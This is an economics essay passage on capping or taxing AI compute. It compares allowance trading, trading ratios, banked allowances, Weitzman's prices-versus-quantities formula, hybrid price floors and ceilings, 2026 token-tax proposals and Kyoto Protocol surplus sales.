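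The equivalent problem in markets for local pollution is a "hot spot", a neighbourhood where pollution rises because nearby plants bought allowances. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, cites a study of the Los Angeles NOx market that found higher concentrations in Wilmington, a minority community, while emissions fell across the region. Other research on that market is mixed. Deschenes and Weber mention one study that found no conflict with equity and another that found larger improvements in richer areas. Hernandez-Cortes and Meng studied California's carbon market in *Do Environmental Markets Cause Environmental Injustice?* (2020). They found that the gap in exposure to local pollution between disadvantaged and other areas was widening before trading began in 2013 and then narrowed, although it grew for a few places in Los Angeles County.

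Hot spots are therefore not inevitable, but they appear when the plants that buy allowances also do the most damage. That overlap is likely in a compute market, because the companies willing to pay most for extra compute are probably those building the most capable systems. Some software improvements also work better at larger scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Using the transformer was equivalent to having 6.3 times as much compute in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as much in runs of 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If that pattern holds for much larger runs, an allowance is worth more to a company that already has many.

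An authority could limit how many allowances one company may hold. In the example from the efficiency argument, one more unit is worth 120 − q to A and 80 − q to B, each starts with 50, and free trade leaves A with 70 and creates 400 in extra value. If no company may hold more than L units, where L is between 50 and 70, the lost value is (70 − L)². A loose limit loses little value because it blocks only the last trades, which are worth the least. A limit of 65 loses 25, a limit of 60 loses 100, and a limit of 50 loses all 400.

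Limiting the size of each training run would restrict trade less, since a company could still buy allowances for many small runs. But the authority would have to count later training of the same model towards the limit. A run limit also wouldn't stop a company from getting ahead through thousands of small experiments.

Trading ratios are a softer tool that requires some buyers to surrender more than one allowance per unit. Christoph's risk multiplier is one example. For air pollution, researchers can calculate the right ratios. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute used an air-quality model to estimate the damage per ton at 10,000 American sources and worked out a ratio for every pair. Even so, Fowlie and Muller (2013), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation When Damages Vary Across Sources*, found that ratios based on damage would have done worse in a major US market than the one-for-one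 trading it used, because cutting pollution cost more than expected. Nobody has a comparable model for compute. A badly chosen ratio can also end trade altogether. If A had to surrender two allowances for every unit above 60, it would stop at 60 units, because one more unit would be worth 60 to it and two allowances from B would cost at least 80.

### Rivalry between buyer and seller

A state that sells a compute allowance to a rival may have a very good reason to fear how the rival will use it, whereas a company that sells a carbon allowance has no such worry about its buyer. Suppose each unit A uses reduces B's security by an amount B values at 10. B will then sell only if the price covers both the unit's value to B and the 10. At the start, with 50 units each, a unit is worth 40 more to A than to B, and this gap shrinks by 2 with every unit traded. The gap reaches 10 after 15 trades, so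 trade stops with A at 65 units instead of the 70 it would reach without the security loss, and the joint gain falls from 400 to 225. If the security loss is 40 per unit, there is no trade. Above 40, B would buy from A.

Stopping at 65 is not a market failure, because five more units would hurt B more than they would help A. B is both the seller and the party harmed, so the price includes the harm. Residents downwind of a power station, by contrast, have no part in the sale of its allowances.

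Fear on both sides does not necessarily reduce trade. If each unit B uses also does 10 worth of harm to A, A has an extra reason to buy, which offsets B's extra reason not to sell. The two again trade until A has 70, but the price rises from 50 to 60. This result depends on every unit doing the same harm. A government that fears falling irreversibly behind would probably put a much higher price on the last few units than on the first.

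The protection also weakens when there are other sellers. If B refuses to sell and A can buy from C, which does not fear A, B suffers the harm anyway and loses the sale, so it has little reason to hold out for the extra 10. The same is true of every other seller that fears A, so A may end up with allowances that all of them would have preferred it not to have.

Neither party counts the harm to states outside the deal, either. Suppose that A and B trade 15 units as before and that each unit A uses does 20 in harm to a third state. The third state loses 300, more than the 225 that A and B gain together. A charge of 20 on each unit sold to A would reduce the trade to 5 units, with a net gain of 25 for the three of them. But to set that charge, the authority has to put a number on the third state's fear, and the third state gains by exaggerating it.

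The problem also exists inside a country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing to build AI that surpasses human scientists, where a catastrophe at any of them would destroy what all three have at stake. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only a third of the extra danger to the group. In an illustrative calibration, the race takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that serves the companies' joint interest. Even that rule does not account for losses to everyone else. A quota sale between two of these companies would not account for the third company's losses or the public's.

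States could ban cross-border sales or give other parties to the agreement a veto. A ban is simple, but it would eliminate the whole gain from trade between A and B if they were in different countries. Vetoes would still allow harmless sales, but each one would involve delay and political bargaining.

Sales to a rival could also make the underlying agreement harder to police. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, also from 2026, Gan models a follower state six months behind a leader that has paused. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, but would need only 4.4 if it had as much compute as the leader. The leader would then have less time to respond to cheating, and deterring cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that sold part of its quota to the follower would bring the two closer to equal compute.

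### Better software and banked allowances

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2028 will do roughly the same harm as one emitted in 2026, but better software will let developers achieve much more with each FLOP. If software efficiency triples every year, the holder of an allowance banked for two years can do nine times as much with it as when it was issued.

Tripling is near the low end of current estimates. An influential 2024 estimate, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares with others, is that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the rate at about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025),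 estimated 16 to 60 times a year for catching up with capabilities that already exist. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed about 10 times a year in February 2026, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and called the evidence "pretty shoddy".

| Efficiency gain per year | Work done by an allowance banked for two years | Time until the danger level falls from 40 units to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 24 months |
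| 3 times | 9 times | 15 months |
| 10 times | 100 times | 7 months |
| 50 times | 2,500 times | 4 months |

The last column returns to the example of ten companies with 10 allowances each. Once 10 units are enough to build the dangerous system, every company can build it without buying more, and a limit on holdings or run size that stays at 40 won't stop them. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that regulators would have to keep lowering any limit on training compute, and that control through compute would fail altogether if a single consumer chip became enough. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, the authority would have to cut the limit by two thirds a year at a threefold gain, or by 90% a year at a tenfold gain.

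These rates might not continue under a cap. If some improvements matter more in larger runs, part of the measured progress comes from growth in the size of runs, which a cap would slow. But Epoch AI also attributes much of the progress to better data, and points out that capabilities kept improving over the past year without much growth in training compute. A cap would slow that kind of progress less.

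Software also differs between companies. Suppose A and B each hold 50 allowances, and A's software is three times as efficient as B's. Measured in units of B's compute, they start with 150 + 50 = 200. If B sells A 20 allowances, they have 210 + 30 = 240. The trade raises their effective compute by 20% without exceeding the cap. This is good if the cap is meant to save electricity, but bad if it is meant to limit what AI can do.

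The banking problem has a partial precedent. From 1999 to 2002, north-eastern American states ran a summer NOx market in which companies could bank allowances, and officials feared that companies would use too many of them in one hot, smoggy season. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004) explains the remedy. Whenever banked allowances exceeded 10% of the regional cap, some of them lost half their value. With a cap of 300,000 and 35,000 allowances banked, for example, a plant with 1,000 banked allowances could use 860 at one per ton and the other 140 at two per ton, covering 930 tons in total.

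By 2002, only 27% of banked allowances still counted in full. Traders paid about $150 to $250 less for banked allowances than for new ones, so they understood the rule. But emissions were below the cap every season, so the discount was never tested in the conditions it was designed for. Plants surrendered about 26,500 allowances at the two-for-one rate, but about 90% of these would otherwise have expired or lost value when a new programme replaced the old one. Some participants complained that the rule was too complex.

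A discount for compute would have to be much steeper and would depend on a disputed estimate of how much more work a unit of compute can do each year. If the authority divided a banked allowance's value by three each year and the true gain was tenfold a year, a two-year-old allowance would still do 11 times as much work as when it was new. Making allowances expire at the end of each year would avoid the need for an estimate, but it would burden companies whose needs vary. A developer that gets 10 allowances a year and trains a 20-unit model every second year would have to sell 10 one year and buy 10 the next. This works if other developers train in the years between, but if they all train when a new generation of chips arrives, they will all need to buy at once.

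### Chips as a stock

Emissions are a flow. A power station that burns no coal this year emits nothing, and one that normally runs half the time can at most double its emissions next year. Chips, by contrast, are a stock, and they keep their capacity to compute even when nobody uses them. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's installed computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If capacity kept growing at that rate while a cap held use constant, owners could lawfully run only about 9% of it after two years, and a country that broke the agreement could increase its use elevenfold almost overnight. A binding cap would discourage companies from buying chips they could not run, but a government that expected the agreement to fail might buy them anyway.

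A related difficulty is that large training runs can finish quickly. The largest known AI data centre has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). It could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 19 hours at full capacity, or about two days at 40% of capacity. Carbon markets compare emissions with allowances after the end of the year, which is soon enough because one factory's excess does little harm by itself. A compute authority that worked the same way might not learn of a dangerous training run until months after it had finished.

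In Gan's model of a pause, compute doubles every six months while both sides hold back. After two years, the follower's catch-up time has shrunk from 12 months to less than six, and voluntary cooperation becomes unsustainable after about 19 months. These timings depend on invented payoffs, and halving the cost of monitoring extends the 19 months to almost 32. But it is clear enough that a cap on use alone gets harder to maintain as idle chips accumulate.

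The authority could cap chips as well as their use, and a buyer would then need an allowance for each. If A had chips for only 60 units and couldn't rent B's idle ones, it would have no reason to buy use allowances beyond 60, and the market would lose 100 of the 400 in gains. An allowance to own a chip also lasts as long as the chip does, so a seller who regrets the deal can't just wait for next year's quota. Leases would reduce that risk.

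### Training, inference and copying

One cap can cover carbon dioxide from both cement works and power stations. Training and inference are harder to cap together, because their risks differ and the same chips can do either. If a cap covers only training, a company with many chips for serving customers can secretly use some of them for training. If one cap covers both, a company can stop serving customers and use its whole quota for training.

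Compute is also harder than pollution to measure in a single unit. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its raw capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6 times. An allowance set in raw operations would therefore have covered much more inference at the end of that year than at the start.

Separate classes of allowance would prevent switching, but at a cost. Suppose the curves for A and B described training and inference within one company. A fixed allowance of 50 units for each use would cost the company 400, the same amount that a ban on trade costs A and B. A less strict rule would let companies use training allowances for inference but not the reverse. This would save nothing in the example, because training is the more valuable use, but it would save the whole 400 if inference were more valuable.

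Training and inference are also hard to separate, because developers use finished models to write training data for new ones. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the EU's AI Act counts this inference towards training compute, whereas most estimates count only the final pre-training run. Developers can also use more compute in training to reduce the amount needed for inference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut inference compute tenfold. A company short of inference allowances might therefore buy training allowances, and the authority would not know whether the larger training run was meant to produce a model that needs less compute to run or a more powerful one.

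Trained models also cross borders more easily than factories or goods, because a developer can copy the file to another country at almost no cost and run it on chips there. This undermines a ban on trading allowances. B can use its own allowances to train a model to A's specifications and then send A the file, which gives A the use of B's quota without any trade in allowances.

To prevent this, the authority could charge the model's training compute to everyone who receives a copy. Five companies that shared a 20-unit model would then need 100 allowances instead of 20, as many as if each had trained the model itself. This would close the loophole but practically end the free release of models. Sharing may even reduce the danger. In Gan's model of racing companies, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule.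 Gan adds that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals read them too.

### A useful input

Nobody wants pollution for its own sake. In the NOx market, coal plants fitted equipment that removed the pollutant and went on selling electricity. Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". People use it for drug discovery and public services as well as for dangerous research, and no equipment can remove only the dangerous uses. The closest equivalent to cleaner technology is better software, which an allowance price would encourage. Such innovation helps a carbon cap achieve its purpose, but it would work against a compute cap meant to limit capabilities.

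Compute can also make AI safer. In Gan's model, a company that devotes 5% of its compute to safety research for a year cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds. A cap that treats safety research like any other use of compute makes it more expensive, along with the work that creates the danger. The authority could issue a separate class of free allowances for safety research, but companies would have a strong incentive to relabel other research as safety.

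Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask whether dearer compute leads companies to take more care. In their theoretical model, rival developers buy compute at a price r per unit and divide it between performance, x_p, and safety, x_s. With a and b as constants, these produce

p = b·x_p^β

s = a·x_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while θ describes how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. Each developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. If σ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster and d is what a disaster costs the developer, its expected payoff is

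u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(x_s + x_p)

The main result is that, when developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β. A higher price reduces spending on both safety and performance. Less spending on safety raises the risk, but weaker systems are easier to make safe, so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so that the dividing line is θ = 1, and suppose a price rise makes a developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41%, which raises a 50% chance to about 59%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, which lowers the chance to about 46%. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely, but they also cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow.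 They solved the model by computer at selected values, so their results are patterns rather than proofs. The model also treats compute as the only input and doesn't let developers enter or leave the race.

An allowance price would act like a rise in r, so the model does not guarantee in general that a cap would increase care. The model also complicates the worry about concentration. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety instead of winning, so the probability of disaster approaches zero. A smaller discount can have the opposite effect, and the result does not hold if developers want powerful AI for its own sake and not only to beat their rivals.

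The model is also relevant to Christoph's risk multipliers, which would give careful developers cheaper compute. Jensen and colleagues find that a discount for the developer who takes safety more seriously sometimes makes everyone less safe, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. If the careful developer is the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, the discount often does more good when given to the less careful one. But their discounts are unconditional, whereas Christoph's depend on passing an evaluation, which gives a developer a direct reason to spend more on safety. Jensen and colleagues leave the effect of conditional discounts to future research.

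## Taxes or caps: choosing between a price and a quantity limit

A cap gives compute a price by making allowances scarce. A government could instead set the price by taxing each unit of compute, and let companies decide how much to use. If the government knew exactly what compute was worth to every company, the choice would make no difference. In the example from the efficiency argument, where one more unit is worth 120 − q to company A and 80 − q to company B, a cap of 100 units leads to an allowance price of 50. With a tax of 50 per unit, A would also use 70 units and B would use 30.

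A tax fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse, so their results differ when the government misjudges how much a unit is worth to the companies. Suppose a new use for AI makes every unit worth 20 more to both companies. Under the tax, A uses 90 units and B uses 50, or 140 in all. Under the cap, they still use 100 in all, and the allowance price rises to 70. If every unit is instead worth 20 less than expected, total use falls to 60 under the tax, and the allowance price falls to 30 under the cap.

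### Weitzman's formula

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which kind of error causes the larger loss. He treats the thing the government wants as a good, such as clean air. For compute, the good is restraint, and q now stands for the number of units of compute that companies give up. The cost of restraint, C(q), is the value of the work the companies would have done with that compute, and its benefit, B(q), is the harm avoided.

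The formula depends on two slopes. C'' is the rate at which the cost of one more unit of restraint rises, and it is positive because companies give up their least valuable uses first. B'' is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because the first cuts remove the worst dangers. The government aims for the level of restraint at which it expects the cost of one more unit to equal the benefit. The true cost of that unit differs from the estimate by an error a, which averages zero and has variance s².

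Under a cap, restraint stays at the planned level whatever the error. Under a tax, companies restrain themselves until one more unit costs them as much as the tax, so if costs are higher than expected by a, they restrain by a/C'' less. If the benefit of each unit were constant, this flexibility would be worth a²/(2C''). But the benefit of a unit rises as restraint falls, which changes the result by B''a²/(2C''²), a negative amount. Adding the two and averaging over all possible errors, which turns a² into s², gives

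advantage of a tax = s²(B'' + C'')/(2C''²)

A tax is better than a cap when C'' is larger than the absolute value of B''. For example, if s² = 4, C'' = 1 and B'' = −0.2, a tax's advantage over a cap is 4 × 0.8/2 = +1.6, so the tax is better. If B'' is −5 instead, the advantage is 4 × (−4)/2 = −8, so the cap is better. Doubling s² would double both figures without changing either choice.

Uncertainty about how strongly companies respond to prices also favours a cap. With the same s² and C'', a B'' of −0.6 gives the tax an advantage of 0.8. If the standard deviation of the companies' response is as large as its average, Weitzman's extended formula gives the cap an advantage of 0.4 instead. This matters for compute because no government has yet seen how AI companies respond to a large compute tax.

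Weitzman also considers the case of many producers. A tax divides the cuts in compute among companies better than fixed quotas do, because the companies that value compute least cut back most. Letting companies trade quotas under a fixed total has the same effect, as Weitzman notes in a comment on Dales, so the formula can be used to compare a tax with cap-and-trade.

### How steeply harm rises with compute

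Suppose a catastrophe costing 10,000 happens if the two companies' total use passes a threshold that experts know is between 95 and 105 units. Each unit in that range then adds 10,000/10 = 1,000 to the expected harm, and units below it add nothing. The government should cap use at 95. Setting a tax of 50 instead would be reckless, because use could reach 140.

If experts know only that the level is somewhere between 60 and 260 units, each unit in that range adds 10,000/200 = 50 to the expected harm. Because that amount is constant, B'' is zero and a tax of 50 is exactly right. A cap of 100 would be worse by 400 whenever the value of compute was 20 higher or lower than expected. Uncertainty about where the danger begins can therefore favor a tax, even though the danger begins abruptly.

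The larger the catastrophe, the more uncertain experts must be about the danger level for a tax to be better than a cap. Suppose their beliefs about that level follow a bell curve. C'' is 0.5 in this example, because a price rise of 1 cuts the companies' total use by 2 units. For a catastrophe costing 10,000, the tax is better at every level of use only if the standard deviation is more than about 70 units. For one costing 100,000, the standard deviation must be more than about 220 units, which exceeds the 200 units the companies would use with no limit. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction therefore has reason to prefer a cap even if they have only a vague idea of where the danger begins.

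If the danger comes from concentrated compute, however, the argument for a cap is an argument for limiting the size of each training run. A tax could also target large runs. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz from when GPT-4 was new, suggests a tax on training runs that rises faster than their size. If the tax were the square of the size, it would be 100 on a run of 10 units and 1,600 on a run of 40, four times as much per unit. This would discourage large runs without banning them, but a company that expected a decisive lead over its rivals might pay the tax anyway.

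### When value and danger rise together

Weitzman's main formula assumes that errors about costs are unrelated to errors about benefits. For compute they are probably linked. A breakthrough in software makes each unit of compute more valuable, which raises the cost of restraint, and may also make it more dangerous, which raises the benefit. In that case, companies under a tax would use more compute just when restraint mattered most.

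If c is the covariance between the two errors, which is positive when they tend to go in the same direction, the formula becomes

advantage of a tax = s²B''/(2C''²) + (s² − 2c)/(2C'')

In the case with B'' = −0.2, the tax's advantage falls from 1.6 to 1.6 − c. If the errors about benefits also have a variance of 4, a correlation of 0.4 removes the advantage, and any stronger correlation favours the cap. Stavins (1996) concluded in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice* that such correlation can turn a case for a tax into a case for a cap, and that the opposite reversal is less likely. Stranlund (2015) showed in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that when the errors are correlated, constant marginal harm is not enough to make a tax the best policy.

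The link could also be negative. A better safety technique might make AI less dangerous and more useful to customers who had not trusted it before. A tax would then let companies expand at the right time, whereas a cap would hold them back until the government issued more allowances. Because software improves so quickly, the positive link probably matters more for compute.

### Price floors, price ceilings and the European reserve

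A government can combine a tax with a cap. In the scheme that Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, companies trade a fixed number of licences. The government pays them a set amount for each unused licence and charges them a set amount for each unit not covered by a licence. No company would sell a licence for less than the payment or buy one for more than the charge, so the payment acts as a price floor and the charge as a price ceiling.

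With a cap of 100, a price floor of 40 and a price ceiling of 60, the two companies use 120 units when compute is worth 20 more than expected and 80 when it is worth 20 less. The table compares this with a tax and a plain cap. In the last column, the harm of one more unit is 50 at a total of 100 and rises by 2 with each further unit.

| | Total use | Price | Gain over plain cap if harm per unit is constant | Gain over plain cap if harm per unit rises steeply |
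|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 100 | 100 | 30 to 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax of 50 | 60 to 140 | 50 | +400 | −1,200 |
| Cap with floor and ceiling | 80 to 120 | 40 to 60 | +300 | −100 |

A government that doesn't know how steeply harm rises might reasonably choose the hybrid, which gets most of the tax's gain if harm rises slowly and avoids most of its loss if harm rises steeply. Stavins (2022), in *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments*, describes a continuum of policies between a pure tax and a pure cap. *Carbon Taxes vs. Cap and Trade* argues that setting a price, through a tax or a hybrid, reduces volatility and expected policy errors.

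A ceiling protects companies from price spikes like the one in the Los Angeles smog market in 2000, but it turns the cap into a tax whenever demand is high. For compute, that could happen during a race. The authority could limit how many extra allowances it sells at the ceiling price, for example to 10. Total use could then never exceed 110, but the price could rise above 60.

The European Union chose to adjust the number of allowances instead of setting a price. Its carbon market had a surplus of allowances in its first phase and built up a larger one after 2008. Factories and power stations emitted less in the recession, and companies brought in cheap credits from abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen from almost €30 in mid-2008 to under €5.

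The EU first postponed the auction of 900 million allowances, then set up the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. If the surplus exceeds 833 million allowances, the EU auctions fewer and puts the difference in the reserve. If the surplus falls below 400 million, the EU releases some from the reserve. The surplus was about 1.65 billion at the end of 2018, and the rules then required the EU to withhold 24% of it, so the EU held back almost 400 million allowances over the twelve months from September 2019. The price reached about €25 in 2019. Much of the increase came in 2018, before the reserve opened, because traders expected allowances to become scarcer. In January 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion of the allowances in the reserve.

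The lower limit exists because companies need some spare allowances for future use. The UK ETS Authority's *Main Authority Response to the Future Markets Policy Consultation* also says that some surplus is helpful to Britain's own carbon market.

A similar reserve for compute would have to work much faster. The EU's reserve began working about ten years after prices fell, while the world's computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. The European reserve also takes allowances only from future auctions, so companies keep the ones they have already saved. With compute, the saved allowances would be the greater worry, because better software would let their holders do more with each one.

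### The 2026 debate on compute and token taxes

Most of the AI taxes proposed in the United States in 2026 are meant to raise money or slow automation, not to prevent dangerous training runs. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive proposals to tax the energy data centres use and tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a bill that would spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure and care if AI caused mass unemployment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options from chip tariffs to a windfall profits tax, without recommending any one of them. The opinion piece *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) calls a tax the best way to make the public a co-owner of AI.

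In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) make the most detailed case for a token tax, which would add a percentage to the price of AI services. At 10%, the AI company would owe 10 cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud company running the model would check the token count from outside. If that failed, it would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from within. Customers' countries would receive the revenue, so those without data centres would still benefit.

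Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. That makes sense for a tax meant to raise revenue, but it would hardly affect frontier training. It would also miss some sales to customers, because many customers are businesses. Mowshowitz adds that a fixed charge each time software calls a model could make things worse, because developers would build more powerful models to get more out of each call. A percentage tax mostly avoids this problem.

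The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, objects that compute is an input to work such as drug discovery and weather forecasting, and that under standard tax theory governments should tax final consumption instead of inputs. He also argues that any legal definition of taxable compute would invite companies to relabel it, that an American tax would push training to Canada or the Gulf, and that the tax would raise little money because compute is a small part of the economy. On revenue, he quotes Anton Korinek, an economist who takes the threat to jobs seriously and also expects little from a compute tax. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* approvingly quotes a passage in which Korinek and Lee Lockwood compare taxing AI computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

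Some supporters of a compute tax want it to raise the price of compute in order to slow automation. Albrecht cites the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson, who calls the tax a sensible way to do this. A government that wants to slow automation needs a different rate from one that wants revenue. In the example, a tax of 25 raises 3,750 and costs the companies 625 in lost value beyond what they pay. A tax of 50 raises 5,000 but costs them 2,500, because the loss grows with the square of the rate. The higher tax raises only a third more money for four times the loss, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm to justify the extra loss.

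Most of Albrecht's objections also apply to a cap, which would raise the price of inputs, need a definition of compute and push work abroad if only one country adopted it. The main disagreement is over whether compute does harm that its users don't pay for. The case against taxing inputs depends on there being no such harm. Many economists want to tax emissions from coal, for example, even though coal is an input. Albrecht is sceptical of such arguments and says compute might also bring benefits that its users aren't paid for, which would be a reason to subsidise it.

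### Why a tax on harm can fail

Economists normally recommend taxing harmful activities by the amount of harm they do to others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether such taxes would work when developers and the public disagree about the danger. In their model, a developer can test an AI system on some users and then decide whether to release it to everyone. Developers are more optimistic than the public, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each developer is.

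One option is to charge developers for harm after it happens. Suppose the regulator thinks a release has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 in damage, or 100 on average, and the developer would earn 50. The release should not go ahead. But if the developer puts the chance at 0.2%, it expects to pay only 20 and releases the system. Limited liability has the same effect even when the two agree on the risk. A developer that accepts the 1% figure but can pay at most 2,000 also expects to pay 20.

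The regulator could charge developers in advance for the harm it expects. In the example, a tax of 100 would stop the release. At the testing stage, though, optimistic developers value testing more because they expect good results, so they test on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to tax optimists more, and every developer would then pretend to be a pessimist. With a single rate, some developers test on too many people and others on too few.

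Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct control does better than a tax. The regulator sets the size of the test, then approves or withdraws the system based on the results. This achieves the best outcome in their model even when liability is limited. A tax can match it only by acting like a prohibition, for example by taking all the revenue of a developer that departs from the approved plan.

The result assumes that the regulator's beliefs are right and that a system can be withdrawn after testing. A regulator that was too fearful would block useful systems just as efficiently, and no one can withdraw an AI model once other people have copied the file. The analysis also concerns release rather than training compute. Still, it suggests a problem with allowances. A cap fixes the total whatever developers believe, but optimists will pay more for allowances, so trade may give the most compute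 to the companies that worry least. Christoph's risk multipliers would help if the evaluators judged risk well.

### Taxes and caps between states

Now suppose A and B are states. If both tax their own companies at 50 per unit, A's government collects 3,500 and B's collects 1,500, and no money moves between the states. Under a cap of 100 with equal quotas, A's companies pay B's companies 1,000 for 20 allowances. Compute use is the same either way, but A would prefer the tax and B the cap. A common tax would spare the two governments an argument over quotas, though it would give B nothing for agreeing. Quotas of 70 and 30 would have the same financial result as the tax.

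A government can undermine a tax more easily than a cap. If A collects 50 per unit but gives its companies 20 per unit in cheap electricity, their use rises from 70 to 90 and the total rises to 120. To detect this, B would have to examine A's whole system of taxes and subsidies, and Ramzanali notes that tax breaks already help fund the American AI boom. Under a cap, the same subsidy would raise the allowance price to 60 and A's use to 80, but the total would stay at 100. A would also have to pay B for the extra units. A tax also does little to restrain a government's own laboratories, since the government would be paying itself.

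States may also need certainty about quantities because they are rivals. One of Weitzman's examples of a sharp bend in benefits is the level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Similarly, a government that fears falling behind wants to know how much compute its rival will use. In the earlier example, a tax of 50 would leave A's use anywhere between 50 and 90, even if A enforced the tax honestly.

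Yet states acting alone may choose taxes even when a joint cap would serve them better. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman 2019) models several jurisdictions that affect one another and finds that, if their uncertainties are independent, each should compare only the slopes of its own marginal harm and marginal cost. Suppose the harm of one more unit rises by 0.8 for each unit in total use and falls equally on A and B. For each state alone, marginal harm rises by 0.4 per unit and marginal cost by 1, so it chooses a tax. For the two together, marginal harm rises by 0.8 and marginal cost by only 0.5, because both can adjust, so a joint cap with trade would be better than a common tax.

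Whether quotas should be tradable between the two states depends on how one state's restraint affects the value of the other's. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that fixed quotas can be better than tradable ones when the things they limit are not perfect substitutes, and that tradable quotas are never the most efficient choice when those things are complements. Restraint by rival states is plausibly complementary, since a pause in American training prevents a race only if China pauses too. A joint cap might therefore work better if companies could trade allowances within each country but not between the two countries.

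## Kyoto Protocol surpluses and the sale of unused national allowances

The main example of states selling parts of their quotas to each other comes from the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Each country received its quota as assigned amount units (AAUs), each covering a tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. Article 17 allowed the countries to trade these units.

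The accounting rules of the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention to which the Protocol belongs, set each quota by a formula:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The 5 stands for the five years of the period, and the base year was 1990 for most countries. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 90% therefore received 450 million units.

### Where the surplus came from

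Industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after 1990, so by 1997 these countries were emitting far less than in their base years. *Ex-post Evaluation of the Kyoto Protocol* (Morel and Shishlov, 2014) puts the drop at 2.22 billion tonnes a year. Russia and Ukraine nevertheless received targets of 100% of base-year emissions. Ukraine received 4.6 billion units and used only 43% of them, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine uses 43% of green house gas emission quota in 2008-2012*. Critics called the spare units "hot air" because they came from economic collapse rather than any effort to cut emissions.

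The negotiators knew about the hot air and expected the United States to buy a lot of it. But the United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew. The 36 countries that remained had a joint target of 4% below base-year emissions and ended up 24% below. Morel and Shishlov calculate that a target without the hot air would have been 22.5% below.

By September 2012 the surplus was about 13.1 billion units, according to *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* (2012), a briefing by the market analysis firm Point Carbon. Russia held 5.9 billion of these, Ukraine 2.6 billion, Poland 0.75 billion and Romania 0.67 billion. Britain and Germany each had about half a billion, partly because of the recession. The campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2012) pointed out that the total was almost three times the European Union's annual emissions. Countries that were still short of units needed only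 11.5 million between them, less than a thousandth of the surplus.

### The sales

Countries sold only a small part of the surplus directly. Point Carbon counted 56 deals for 314 million units between 2008 and mid-2012. Japanese companies bought about 37% of these, and the governments of Japan and Spain were the next largest buyers. The Czech Republic was the largest seller, with about a third, followed by Estonia and Ukraine. Russia, which had the most to sell, stayed out of this market for domestic political reasons.

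The first announced deals came in autumn 2008, when Hungary sold 8 million units to Belgium and Spain, according to 3CSEP's *Green Investment Schemes*. Point Carbon put the price of the earliest sales at €14 a unit. Prices fell to about €10 in 2009, €6 in late 2011 and under €2 by mid-2012. Estonia earned €388 million from 72.6 million units, or about €5.30 each.

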